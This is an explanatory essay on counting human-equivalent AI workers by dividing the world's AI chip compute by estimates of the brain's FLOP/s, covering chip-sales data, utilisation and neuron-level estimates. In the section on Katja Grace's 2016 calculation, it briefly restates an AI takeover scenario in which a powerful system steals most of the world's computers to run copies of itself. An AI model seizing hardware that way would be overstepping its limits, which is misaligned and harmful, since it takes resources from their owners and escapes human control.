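# Counting human-equivalent AI workers by dividing global AI compute by the brain's FLOP/s

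## The calculation and where it came from

Suppose software existed that could do any intellectual work a person can do. How many copies of it could the world's present chips run at the same time? A common way to get a rough answer is to add up the speed of the chips and divide by an estimate of the computation a human brain performs:

N = C / b

Here C is the compute stock, the combined peak speed of the AI chips installed at a given date. The divisor b is the computing speed assigned to one brain, and N is the number of human-level workers that could run at once.

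Researchers state both C and b in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form resembling scientific notation. Dividing C by b cancels the unit and leaves a plain count. If all the chips together did 1,000 FLOP/s and each worker needed 10 FLOP/s, the chips could run 100 workers. The real quantities are so large, and b is so uncertain, that people discuss them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

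The chips are accelerators, which are designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, does very roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers use accelerators mainly for training, which produces a model, and inference, which is running a trained model. In the formula, every chip in the world runs inference, but companies also use their chips for training. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 44% of its computing capacity for inference and the rest for training and experiments.

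That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which also explains why people want such a count. If a shortage of labour limits economic growth, a workforce that expands as fast as chip production could raise growth enormously. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which is far faster than the human population can grow.

### One computer against one brain

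Early calculations of this kind compared computers with the brain to predict when machines would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know when a machine as powerful as a brain would be cheap enough to be worth using. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of the day ran at a few million MIPS, a few per cent of that figure, and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up such a machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. He focused on a price of about $1,000 per "brain", and by extending the trend in computing costs he expected machines to reach it in the 2020s.

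In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil ran a similar calculation with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2×10^16 calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of the whole human race, which he took to be 10 billion brains, around 2049.

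Neither forecast depended much on an accurate figure for the brain. Kurzweil pointed out that an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years, because he expected computing power per dollar to keep doubling about once a year. At that pace, a hundredfold error in b shifts the date by between six and seven years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil halved his brain figure to 10^16 and kept the same dates. A count of workers is much more sensitive to such errors, because making b a hundred times larger makes N a hundred times smaller. Estimates that were good enough for predicting a decade therefore became much less reliable when people used them as divisors.

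Kurzweil's 2005 book also came close to a worldwide count. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. By its account, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second by the early 2030s, when the world would be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's purchases would then provide at least 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for all living human brains. AI Impacts objected that this compares one year's hardware production with all living brains, when the natural comparison is between those brains and all the hardware in service. A year's production and the total in service are probably close if hardware lasts only a few years.

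The same comparison was made using measurements of existing hardware. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers carried out 6.4×10^18 instructions per second in 2007. USC's statement on their study, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), described this as the same general order of magnitude as the number of nerve impulses in a single human brain. Dividing one by the other gives a count of about one worker, but this assumes that one computer instruction is equivalent to one nerve impulse, which nobody had shown.

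### Grace's division of the world's hardware

In September 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts did the full division in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016). She began with a familiar AI takeover story, in which a newly powerful system steals most of the world's computers and uses them to run more of its own software. How alarming that step should be depends on how much hardware there is and how efficiently the system can turn it into intelligence. AI Impacts had a tentative estimate of the amount of hardware, and Grace used the human brain as a reference point for efficiency. Brains produce intelligent behaviour, so their efficiency is somewhere in the right range, and she judged one data point better than none. She added that some routes to AI, especially software copies of actual brains, might end up about as efficient as the originals.

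Her hardware figure came from AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which put all the world's computers at 2×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. AI Impacts had worked mainly from world spending on hardware and the price of the cheapest chips. The brain figures came from a survey of published estimates, which ran from 3×10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s with a median of 10^18. Dividing one by the other gives these numbers of brains:

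| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Hardware at 2×10^20 FLOP/s | Hardware at 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^13 | about 7 million | 50 million |
| 10^18 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 10^25 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |

At the median estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, all the computers on Earth together would have supplied between 200 and 1,500 extra human minds. At the highest estimate, they could not have run even one. Grace's upper bound was "less than a hundred million", about 1% of the world's population, and she thought the true number was probably far lower.

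She concluded that if someone had worked out how to copy brains into software in 2016, at the median efficiency, and had then acquired every computer in the world, they would have gained about as many minds as a project, such as Facebook, that could spend a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. She wrote that this would be remarkable but would not dwarf everything else going on in the world. She assumed by default that hardware would grow 25% a year, which multiplies the stock by about 70,000 over fifty years. Starting from 1,500 brains, that gives roughly 100 million, still well short of the human population.

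Grace called the brain estimates, which differed by twelve orders of magnitude, very inaccurate. She told readers not to trust a fifty-year hardware projection, and to think further before basing any decision on the result. She defended the calculation by saying she would "strongly favor sketchy projections over none". AI Impacts has since marked the hardware page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015.

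The median deserved more scrutiny, because the published figures behind it do not all estimate the same thing. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* traces three prominent entries to a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain in software at different levels of detail. Their estimates were 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for a model that also included the cells' metabolism. Doing the brain's work may not require simulating its metabolism. With fewer emulation estimates on the list, the median would have been lower and Grace's count of a few hundred minds would have been higher.

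### Brains and workers

One unit of N is a brain's worth of computation running at human speed without a break. A week has 168 hours, so each unit does the work of 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Grace's 200 to 1,500 brains would therefore do the work of 840 to 6,300 full-time employees, which matters a little for her comparison with a company's payroll. Accounting for holidays and sick leave would raise the factor further.

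The two units are easy to confuse. In the same October 2025 post, Epoch AI illustrated the brain division with OpenAI's inference capacity, which it put at about 10^25 FLOP per day. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.6×10^19 FLOP in twenty-four hours, so the result is a little over 100,000 brains running around the clock. Epoch AI compared this with its own estimate of 7 million digital workers, which it reached by comparing the amount of text that models process with the amount a person processes in an eight-hour day. If each brain were also counted for only eight hours of computation a day, the same capacity would yield about 350,000. This correction is small compared with the gap between the two methods, and tiny compared with the uncertainty in b, but it is simple arithmetic and there is no reason to omit it.

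"At human speed" is also a convention. In the arithmetic, chips that can run a million instances at human speed could instead run 100,000 at ten times that speed and do the same amount of thinking per day. N therefore measures the rate at which labour is done, and it is a headcount only if someone chooses to run the software at human speed.

### The software the division assumes

The calculation assumes that suitable software exists. Kurzweil said that hardware as powerful as a brain is necessary but not sufficient, and that how the computation is organised matters just as much. When Grace wrote, there was, in her words, no idea how to get the conversion of hardware into general AI "above zero". So N is the size of the workforce the chips could support if someone supplied a program that does a person's work on b FLOP/s. It doesn't measure how hard that program is to write or train.

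The definition of b includes the same condition. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020), working for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can perform, given the right software. He thought that software might be very hard to create. Because the brain does no floating-point arithmetic that anyone could count, brain FLOP/s in this sense means the amount of computation that would be sufficient for those tasks.

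It is reasonable to leave training out of the divisor because trained software can be copied. Moravec observed in 1998 that each animal must learn for itself, while a robot's training can happen once, on big computers at the factory, and then be copied into any number of machines. Producing the first worker may take huge resources, but the second needs only enough hardware to run on. Copying is also why the calculation, unlike any about people, can go from one human-level program to millions of workers in a single step.

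When software can do only part of a person's work, the count applies only to that part. Epoch AI limited its estimate to tasks that models could already do, and warned that 7 million digital workers did not mean OpenAI could fill the jobs of 7 million employees.

### The same division on today's chips

Both inputs have changed since 2016. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated about 4×10^21 FLOP/s for GPUs and TPUs alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses every accelerator as a number of H100s. Every worked example below uses a reference stock, C, of 20 million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 2×10^22 FLOP/s, which is a round figure for the end of 2025. The actual stock in late 2026 is larger, since the computing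 power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

The divisor has changed more than the amount of compute. Carlsmith's main range, based on the signals that neurons exchange, runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. Grace's median was 10^18, a thousand times higher. The reference stock would support 20,000 brains at 10^18 FLOP/s each and 20 million at 10^15. In the rise from Grace's few hundred minds to 20 million, hardware growth accounts for a factor of between 13 and 100, and the lower figure for the brain accounts for the other factor of 1,000.

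Across Carlsmith's range the division runs as follows:

| Brain FLOP/s (b) | 2×10^22 / b: instances running without a break | Equivalent forty-hour workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 8.4 billion |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 84 million |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 840,000 |

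## Measuring the world's AI compute

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue and occasional shipment figures that chip companies publish, then converts that number into operations per second. The chip count is fairly reliable, but it is less clear how much of the chips' rated speed is available for running AI workers.

### From revenue to chips

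Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company and discloses the most about its sales. Every quarter it reports its data centre revenue, split into computing and networking. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and $111 billion in the three quarters after that. Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of this as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's hardware revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia told investors about the shift from one generation to the next, and divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate the number of chips. For the third quarter of 2025, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates about 541,000 Nvidia B300 chips at roughly $43,000 each, or about $23 billion.

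Chip prices are the least certain input to Epoch AI's estimate, since Nvidia doesn't publish them and press reports for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures in late 2025 that can be used to check the estimate. He said that, outside China, the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the throughput of a Hopper, so Huang's figures are equivalent to 11.6 million H100s and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million. A gap of about 7% is very good for an estimate based on quarterly accounts and press reports of prices.

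Epoch AI uses different methods for the other manufacturers. Google designs its TPUs but buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings. It estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's margin to the cost of the components. Amazon has disclosed how many of its Trainium2 chips it deployed. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

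Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval for its estimates where it can. The interval for the B300 entry runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips. The interval for Google's TPU v7 in the same quarter is proportionally much wider, from 24,000 to 78,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia figures most and its Trainium figures least, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total.

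### H100-equivalents and number formats

Counting chips would mislead because their speeds differ widely. The H20, which Nvidia cut down to comply with American export rules for China, has about 15% of an H100's peak throughput, while a B300 has 2.5 times as much as an H100. Epoch AI therefore divides each chip's peak throughput by that of the H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips, so the 541,000 B300s become 1.37 million H100-equivalents. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped grew by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to some 800,000, while their combined throughput doubled because the newer chips were faster.

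A chip's peak speed, though, depends on the number format, which sets how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each number. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and sixteen bits can represent 65,536. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

Epoch AI's conversion compares chips by their peak "dense" 8-bit operations per second, a figure that excludes the speedup from skipping zeros. For chips with no 8-bit mode, it uses 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference, and the major labs also use them for training. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2×10^15. At 16 bits, the H100 does about 10^15.

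So 20 million H100-equivalents amount to 4×10^22 operations per second at 8 bits and 2×10^22 at 16 bits. The reference stock is the 16-bit figure. Because chips' relative speeds are much the same in either format, one can convert Epoch AI's total to operations per second by multiplying it by the H100's speed in the chosen format.

The precision at which chips are counted should match the precision assumed in the brain estimate. A figure such as 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain means little as a divisor unless it specifies how precise each operation must be. If the brain's work needs 16-bit arithmetic, the reference stock supports 20 million workers at that figure. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough. In that case the same chips support 40 million workers, and using their 16-bit FLOP/s would give only half that count. Using 4-bit arithmetic, on chips that support it, would roughly double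 the count again.

### The size of the stock and its growth

Epoch AI's total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents dates from January 2026. Its May article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), gives a figure of around 20 million for the end of 2025. The two are compatible because the January total relied on Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025, and the May article puts sales through September 2025 at about 16 million. By these figures, the total grew by about four million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025.

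Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the throughput sold in each quarter since 2022 and found that sales grew by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. If sales grow exponentially at a steady rate, the accumulated stock soon grows at the same rate. The stock roughly tripled in 2025.

That trend is steep partly because of an exceptional 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 the rate has been 2.5 times a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant, and they think it may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Over three years, the stock of compute would grow 36-fold at 3.3 times a year and 16-fold at 2.5 times a year, so the choice of rate greatly changes a projected worker count.

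*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data for July 2026 to give more than 60 very large data centres a combined 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of roughly 44 million. But some of the 60 sites are still under construction, so the percentage compares planned capacity with working capacity, and 44 million may be too high. The sales trend gives a lower total for mid-2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. Sales 2.5 times as large would add about 33 million over 2026, and the total would reach about 33 million by the middle of the year and a little over 50 million by the end. A separate Epoch AI figure, from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, supports the year-end total. It puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6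 times, which would turn 20 million into 52 million.

Multiplying any count based on the reference stock by about 2.5 therefore updates it to the end of 2026.

### From peak speed to usable speed

All of these totals are peak speeds taken from specification sheets for purchased chips. Estimating how much computing AI workers could actually use requires several corrections, of which the first is the largest.

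Real workloads never reach a chip's peak performance. During inference, the arithmetic units are often idle while data is fetched from memory, and servers are partly idle when demand is low. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference in 2025, but its data on chip use does not model utilisation, so the range is not based on detailed measurements. Applying it to the reference stock leaves 10^21 to 6×10^21 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is equivalent to 1 to 6 million workers, compared with 20 million at peak performance.

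This range can change over time. Li found that over a year in which compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, the capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew by a factor of 4.6. Li measured agentic inference capacity with an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Useful inference per unit of peak speed therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, so chips sold in 2026 may well sit higher in the range than those sold in 2023.

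Nobody has a worldwide figure comparable to OpenAI's 44% for inference. OpenAI's figure is a questionable guide to the global share, because much of the world's AI compute is used for tasks unlike office work. In mid-2025, industry analysts estimated that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran its recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

Whether to apply this correction depends on what the count is for. It isn't needed when estimating how many workers the chips could support in an emergency, with every other use suspended. But if the workers would run alongside the research, training and advertising that companies already pay for, the estimate should cut the compute stock by half or more.

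**Chips not yet installed.** Epoch AI's totals count chips from about the time of delivery, when they may still be in a warehouse, in transit or in a half-built server. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Some delays are harder to foresee, as when overheating racks held up many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. So many chips are new that even a short delay leaves a large share of the stock idle. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they start two quarters after.

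Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but this hardly matters because the stock has grown so much. In its quarterly data, the Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the stock would have been 8% smaller. Most are probably still in service.

**Gaming cards.** Unlike the previous correction, this one raises the total. Epoch AI leaves out the graphics cards in home computers, although some researchers use them for AI, and it gives no total for them. AI Impacts' early-2023 total for all GPUs and TPUs, 4×10^21 FLOP/s, gives a rough idea of how much they might add. Epoch AI's entries for chips sold between the start of 2022 and the end of March 2023 come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 4×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth as much. Gaming cards presumably make up a good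 part of the difference, along with data centre chips sold before 2022, though the two estimates may also assume different number formats. Even the whole difference would add only 18% to the reference stock. People have bought more cards since, so an allowance of up to 50% seems generous. Using the cards would be difficult, though, because they are spread across millions of homes with ordinary internet connections.

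### Whose chips

The number of human-equivalent workers also depends on whose compute is counted. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is similarly concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

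The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's total, gives around half of its AI computing to its cloud business, much of it for outside customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, using the power that each type of Nvidia server draws. A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible.

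That was 10% to 15% of the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's central estimates for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI brings the total for the five largest American developers to about 6 million. The last column of the table is each group's 16-bit peak speed divided by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, before any correction for utilisation.

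| Chips counted, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Workers at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 20 million |
| All chips running, with a one-quarter lag | 16 million | 16 million |
| Five largest cloud owners | 14 million | 14 million |
| Five largest American developers, by use | 6 million | 6 million |
| OpenAI, by use | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly twelve, and none of that difference is measurement error. Researchers disagree about which row a worker count should use, but stating the row makes clear what the count means.

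### An error budget for the numerator

For the whole world at the end of 2025, each correction is a multiplier on the reference stock of 2×10^22 FLOP/s, with a low and a high value. The ranges for utilisation, chips sold and installation come from Epoch AI. The others are rougher estimates based on the evidence above.

| Source of uncertainty | Multiplier, low to high | High divided by low | Orders of magnitude |
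|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.05 to 0.30 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Share of chips running inference | 0.44 to 1 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| Number format, 16 or 8 bits | 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Number of chips sold | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Chips not yet installed | 0.6 to 1 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Gaming cards | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Retired chips | 0.92 to 1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |

Multiplying all seven ratios gives a factor of about 150, but the uncertainty is that large only if every item errs in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to square the values in the last column, add the squares and take the square root. The result is 1.0 orders of magnitude, so the top of the numerator's range is about ten times the bottom. A more pessimistic assumption is that the three largest conventions, utilisation, inference share and number format, are all at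 their low values or all at their high ones, which gives a factor of 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the midpoints of each row, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.10, so the best single guess for usable compute is about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, a tenth of the reference stock. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this is about 2 million workers, with a range from roughly 650,000 to 6.5 million. Dividing peak speed by the same brain figure gives 20 million, well above that range.

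When the uncertainties are squared and added, utilisation contributes about 60% of the total, while number format and the number of chips sold contribute 9% each. Most of Epoch AI's effort goes into estimating the number of chips sold. Knowing that number exactly would narrow the combined uncertainty only from a factor of ten to about nine, whereas knowing utilisation exactly would narrow it to about four.

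## Estimating the brain's computation from neurons and synapses

Neurons are brain cells that communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, where it triggers the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cells' voltage. If a cell's voltage rises past a threshold, the cell fires its own spike.

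The most common way to estimate brain FLOP/s is to count these events and assign a number of FLOPs to each. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls this the mechanistic method and uses it to get his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The chemistry inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced those signals could leave out the rest of the chemistry and still do what the brain does. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to model the effects of spikes at synapses, whether each neuron fires, and learning. He then considers whether anything else in the brain would add much.

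### How many spikes arrive

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes through synapses each second. Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

Biologists can count neurons fairly well. A human brain has about 86 billion, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^11. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. A standard textbook gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total.

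The top of that range is probably too high. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15. He thinks the larger number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Other figures that Carlsmith cites support this. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with comparatively few synapses. The cortex has 10 to 20 billion neurons, so even 10,000 synapses on each would total at most 2×10^14. AI Impacts estimates that the whole brain has 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses.

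The firing rate is more disputed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these averages may be too high, because traditional recording methods tend to detect the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

The best evidence for a low average firing rate is that spikes use a lot of energy. In a 2003 paper, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that one spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. He put the consumption of the whole cortex at 3.4×10^21 molecules a minute, or 5.7×10^19 a second. If 20 billion cortical neurons each fired once a second, their spikes would use 4.8×10^19 molecules a second, about 85% of that total. He estimated that neurons need another 28% to maintain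 their resting voltage, so an average of one spike a second would take more ATP than the cortex consumes.

Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. When he chose assumptions that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, he still got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith gives these energy figures the most weight, so his range for the average firing rate stops at 1 spike a second. Several of the experts he consulted use 1 to 10. If 10 were right, the upper end of his estimate of the synapses' computation would rise tenfold, but Lennie's estimates would have to be too low by a factor of between 10 and 100.

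Many older estimates were higher because they assumed firing rates of around 100 a second. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per connection per second, and replacing that with 0.1 to 1 lowers his estimate from 2×10^16 to between 10^13 and 10^14. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached 10^17 by assuming 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. Carlsmith points out that such estimates differ mostly in their synapse counts and firing rates. They all use the same method, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the method is right.

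The brain's energy supply also limits which synapse counts and firing rates can occur together. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy each time it fires, so 10^15 synapses may be incompatible with an average of one spike a second. With 2×10^14 synapses and Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second, synapses receive a total of about 3×10^13 spikes each second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

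### From one operation to a hundred

Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per spike through a synapse. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which determines how far an arriving spike moves the receiving cell's voltage. A program can represent this with one FLOP by adding the weight to a running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. In the usual analogy, the number that an artificial neuron passes on corresponds to a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey, so each spike corresponds to fewer than two operations. The additions also needn't be very precise. A neuron's voltage has 6 to 7 bits of meaningful resolution by one textbook estimate, which is part of the reason Carlsmith thinks 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

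Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for details that a single addition leaves out. A spike changes the receiving cell's voltage gradually, by opening channels in the membrane through which current rises and fades over some milliseconds. The timing can matter, because inputs that overlap are more likely to make the cell fire. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has written on brain-inspired circuits, counts 40 FLOP per spike for tracking this change in conductance. Two of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought a program could summarise the effect with little compute or leave it out.

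Synapses are also unreliable. At some release sites, fewer than one spike in ten releases any chemical. Carlsmith expects this to add little to the computation required, since a program could imitate it with a random draw from a simple distribution. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways.

Learning also has to fit within the 100. Many tasks, such as tying shoelaces, need hardly any learning once a person knows how to do them, but acquiring a new skill is itself something a brain can do. Nobody knows what rule the brain follows when it adjusts its synapses, so Carlsmith looked at the cost of rules that researchers have proposed:

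- Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. They cost perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- Gradient descent, which developers use to train AI models, sends corrections backwards through the network. Learning this way roughly doubles the cost of running the network.
- A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that it multiplies the cost by 2 to 30.

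Some mathematically stronger methods would require vastly more computation in a network as large as the brain, but Carlsmith hadn't heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

Many of the physical changes behind learning are slow. In one study, adult mice lost and regrew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, over two weeks. A program could use many operations to simulate each such change without noticeably raising the total. Lennie attributed a little over half of the cortex's energy use to spikes and to keeping neurons ready to fire, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If energy use were a fair guide to computation, including learning would less than double the estimate. But it may be a poor guide, since some processes that use hardly any energy take a lot of computation to simulate.

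Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike probably covers learning as well, though he counts learning among the method's largest uncertainties. With 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second, the estimate for synapses is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Deciding when to fire

A program also has to reproduce how each neuron turns its incoming signals into spikes. This could take roughly as much compute as the synapses, even though the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. The synapse estimate counts only spikes, which reach a given synapse at most about once a second, while a simulated neuron may have to update its voltage a thousand times a second.

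The cost depends on the neuron model, and Carlsmith uses three models to set his low, middle and high figures.

| Neuron model | Arithmetic | FLOP/s per neuron (rounded) | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 1,000,000 | 10^17 |

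A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a standard component of artificial neural networks. It adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to produce spikes, and can reproduce many behaviours of real neurons, such as firing more and more slowly under a constant input. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, uses several differential equations to track how different charged particles cross the cell's membrane. In the version whose compute Carlsmith estimates, the whole neuron has a single voltage.

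He considers the Izhikevich model a reasonable default and thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is probably more than enough. He has the impression that a substantial fraction, perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists who have formed a view would agree. The figures also assume that a program recalculates every neuron at every step, which may be wasteful. Sarpeshkar counts one millisecond of Hodgkin–Huxley, or 1,200 FLOP, only when a neuron fires. At one spike a second, this gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousand times less than the bottom row of the table.

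Fairly simple models can predict the activity of real neurons well in some experiments. When researchers injected a fluctuating current into neurons in brain slices, such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Dong Song and colleagues recorded the signals entering one region of a rat's hippocampus during a memory task and used them to predict the region's output, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy.

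These successes are hard to generalise from. Injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its input. Researchers can't record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they can't test a model on the full range of inputs a neuron receives in life. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions need to be, because in most of the brain researchers don't know what task a given neuron helps with.

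A simulated animal that behaved like the real one would be much better evidence. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, so no one had demonstrated, even for a worm, that any of these neuron models is good enough. A shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure doesn't show that neurons take a lot of compute to simulate.

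### Time-steps and dendrites

The estimate rises sharply if a program has to update every synapse at every time step. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and one-millisecond steps, it must make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. At one FLOP per update, that is 1,000 to 10,000 times Carlsmith's low estimate for the same number of synapses, and shorter steps would require even more computation.

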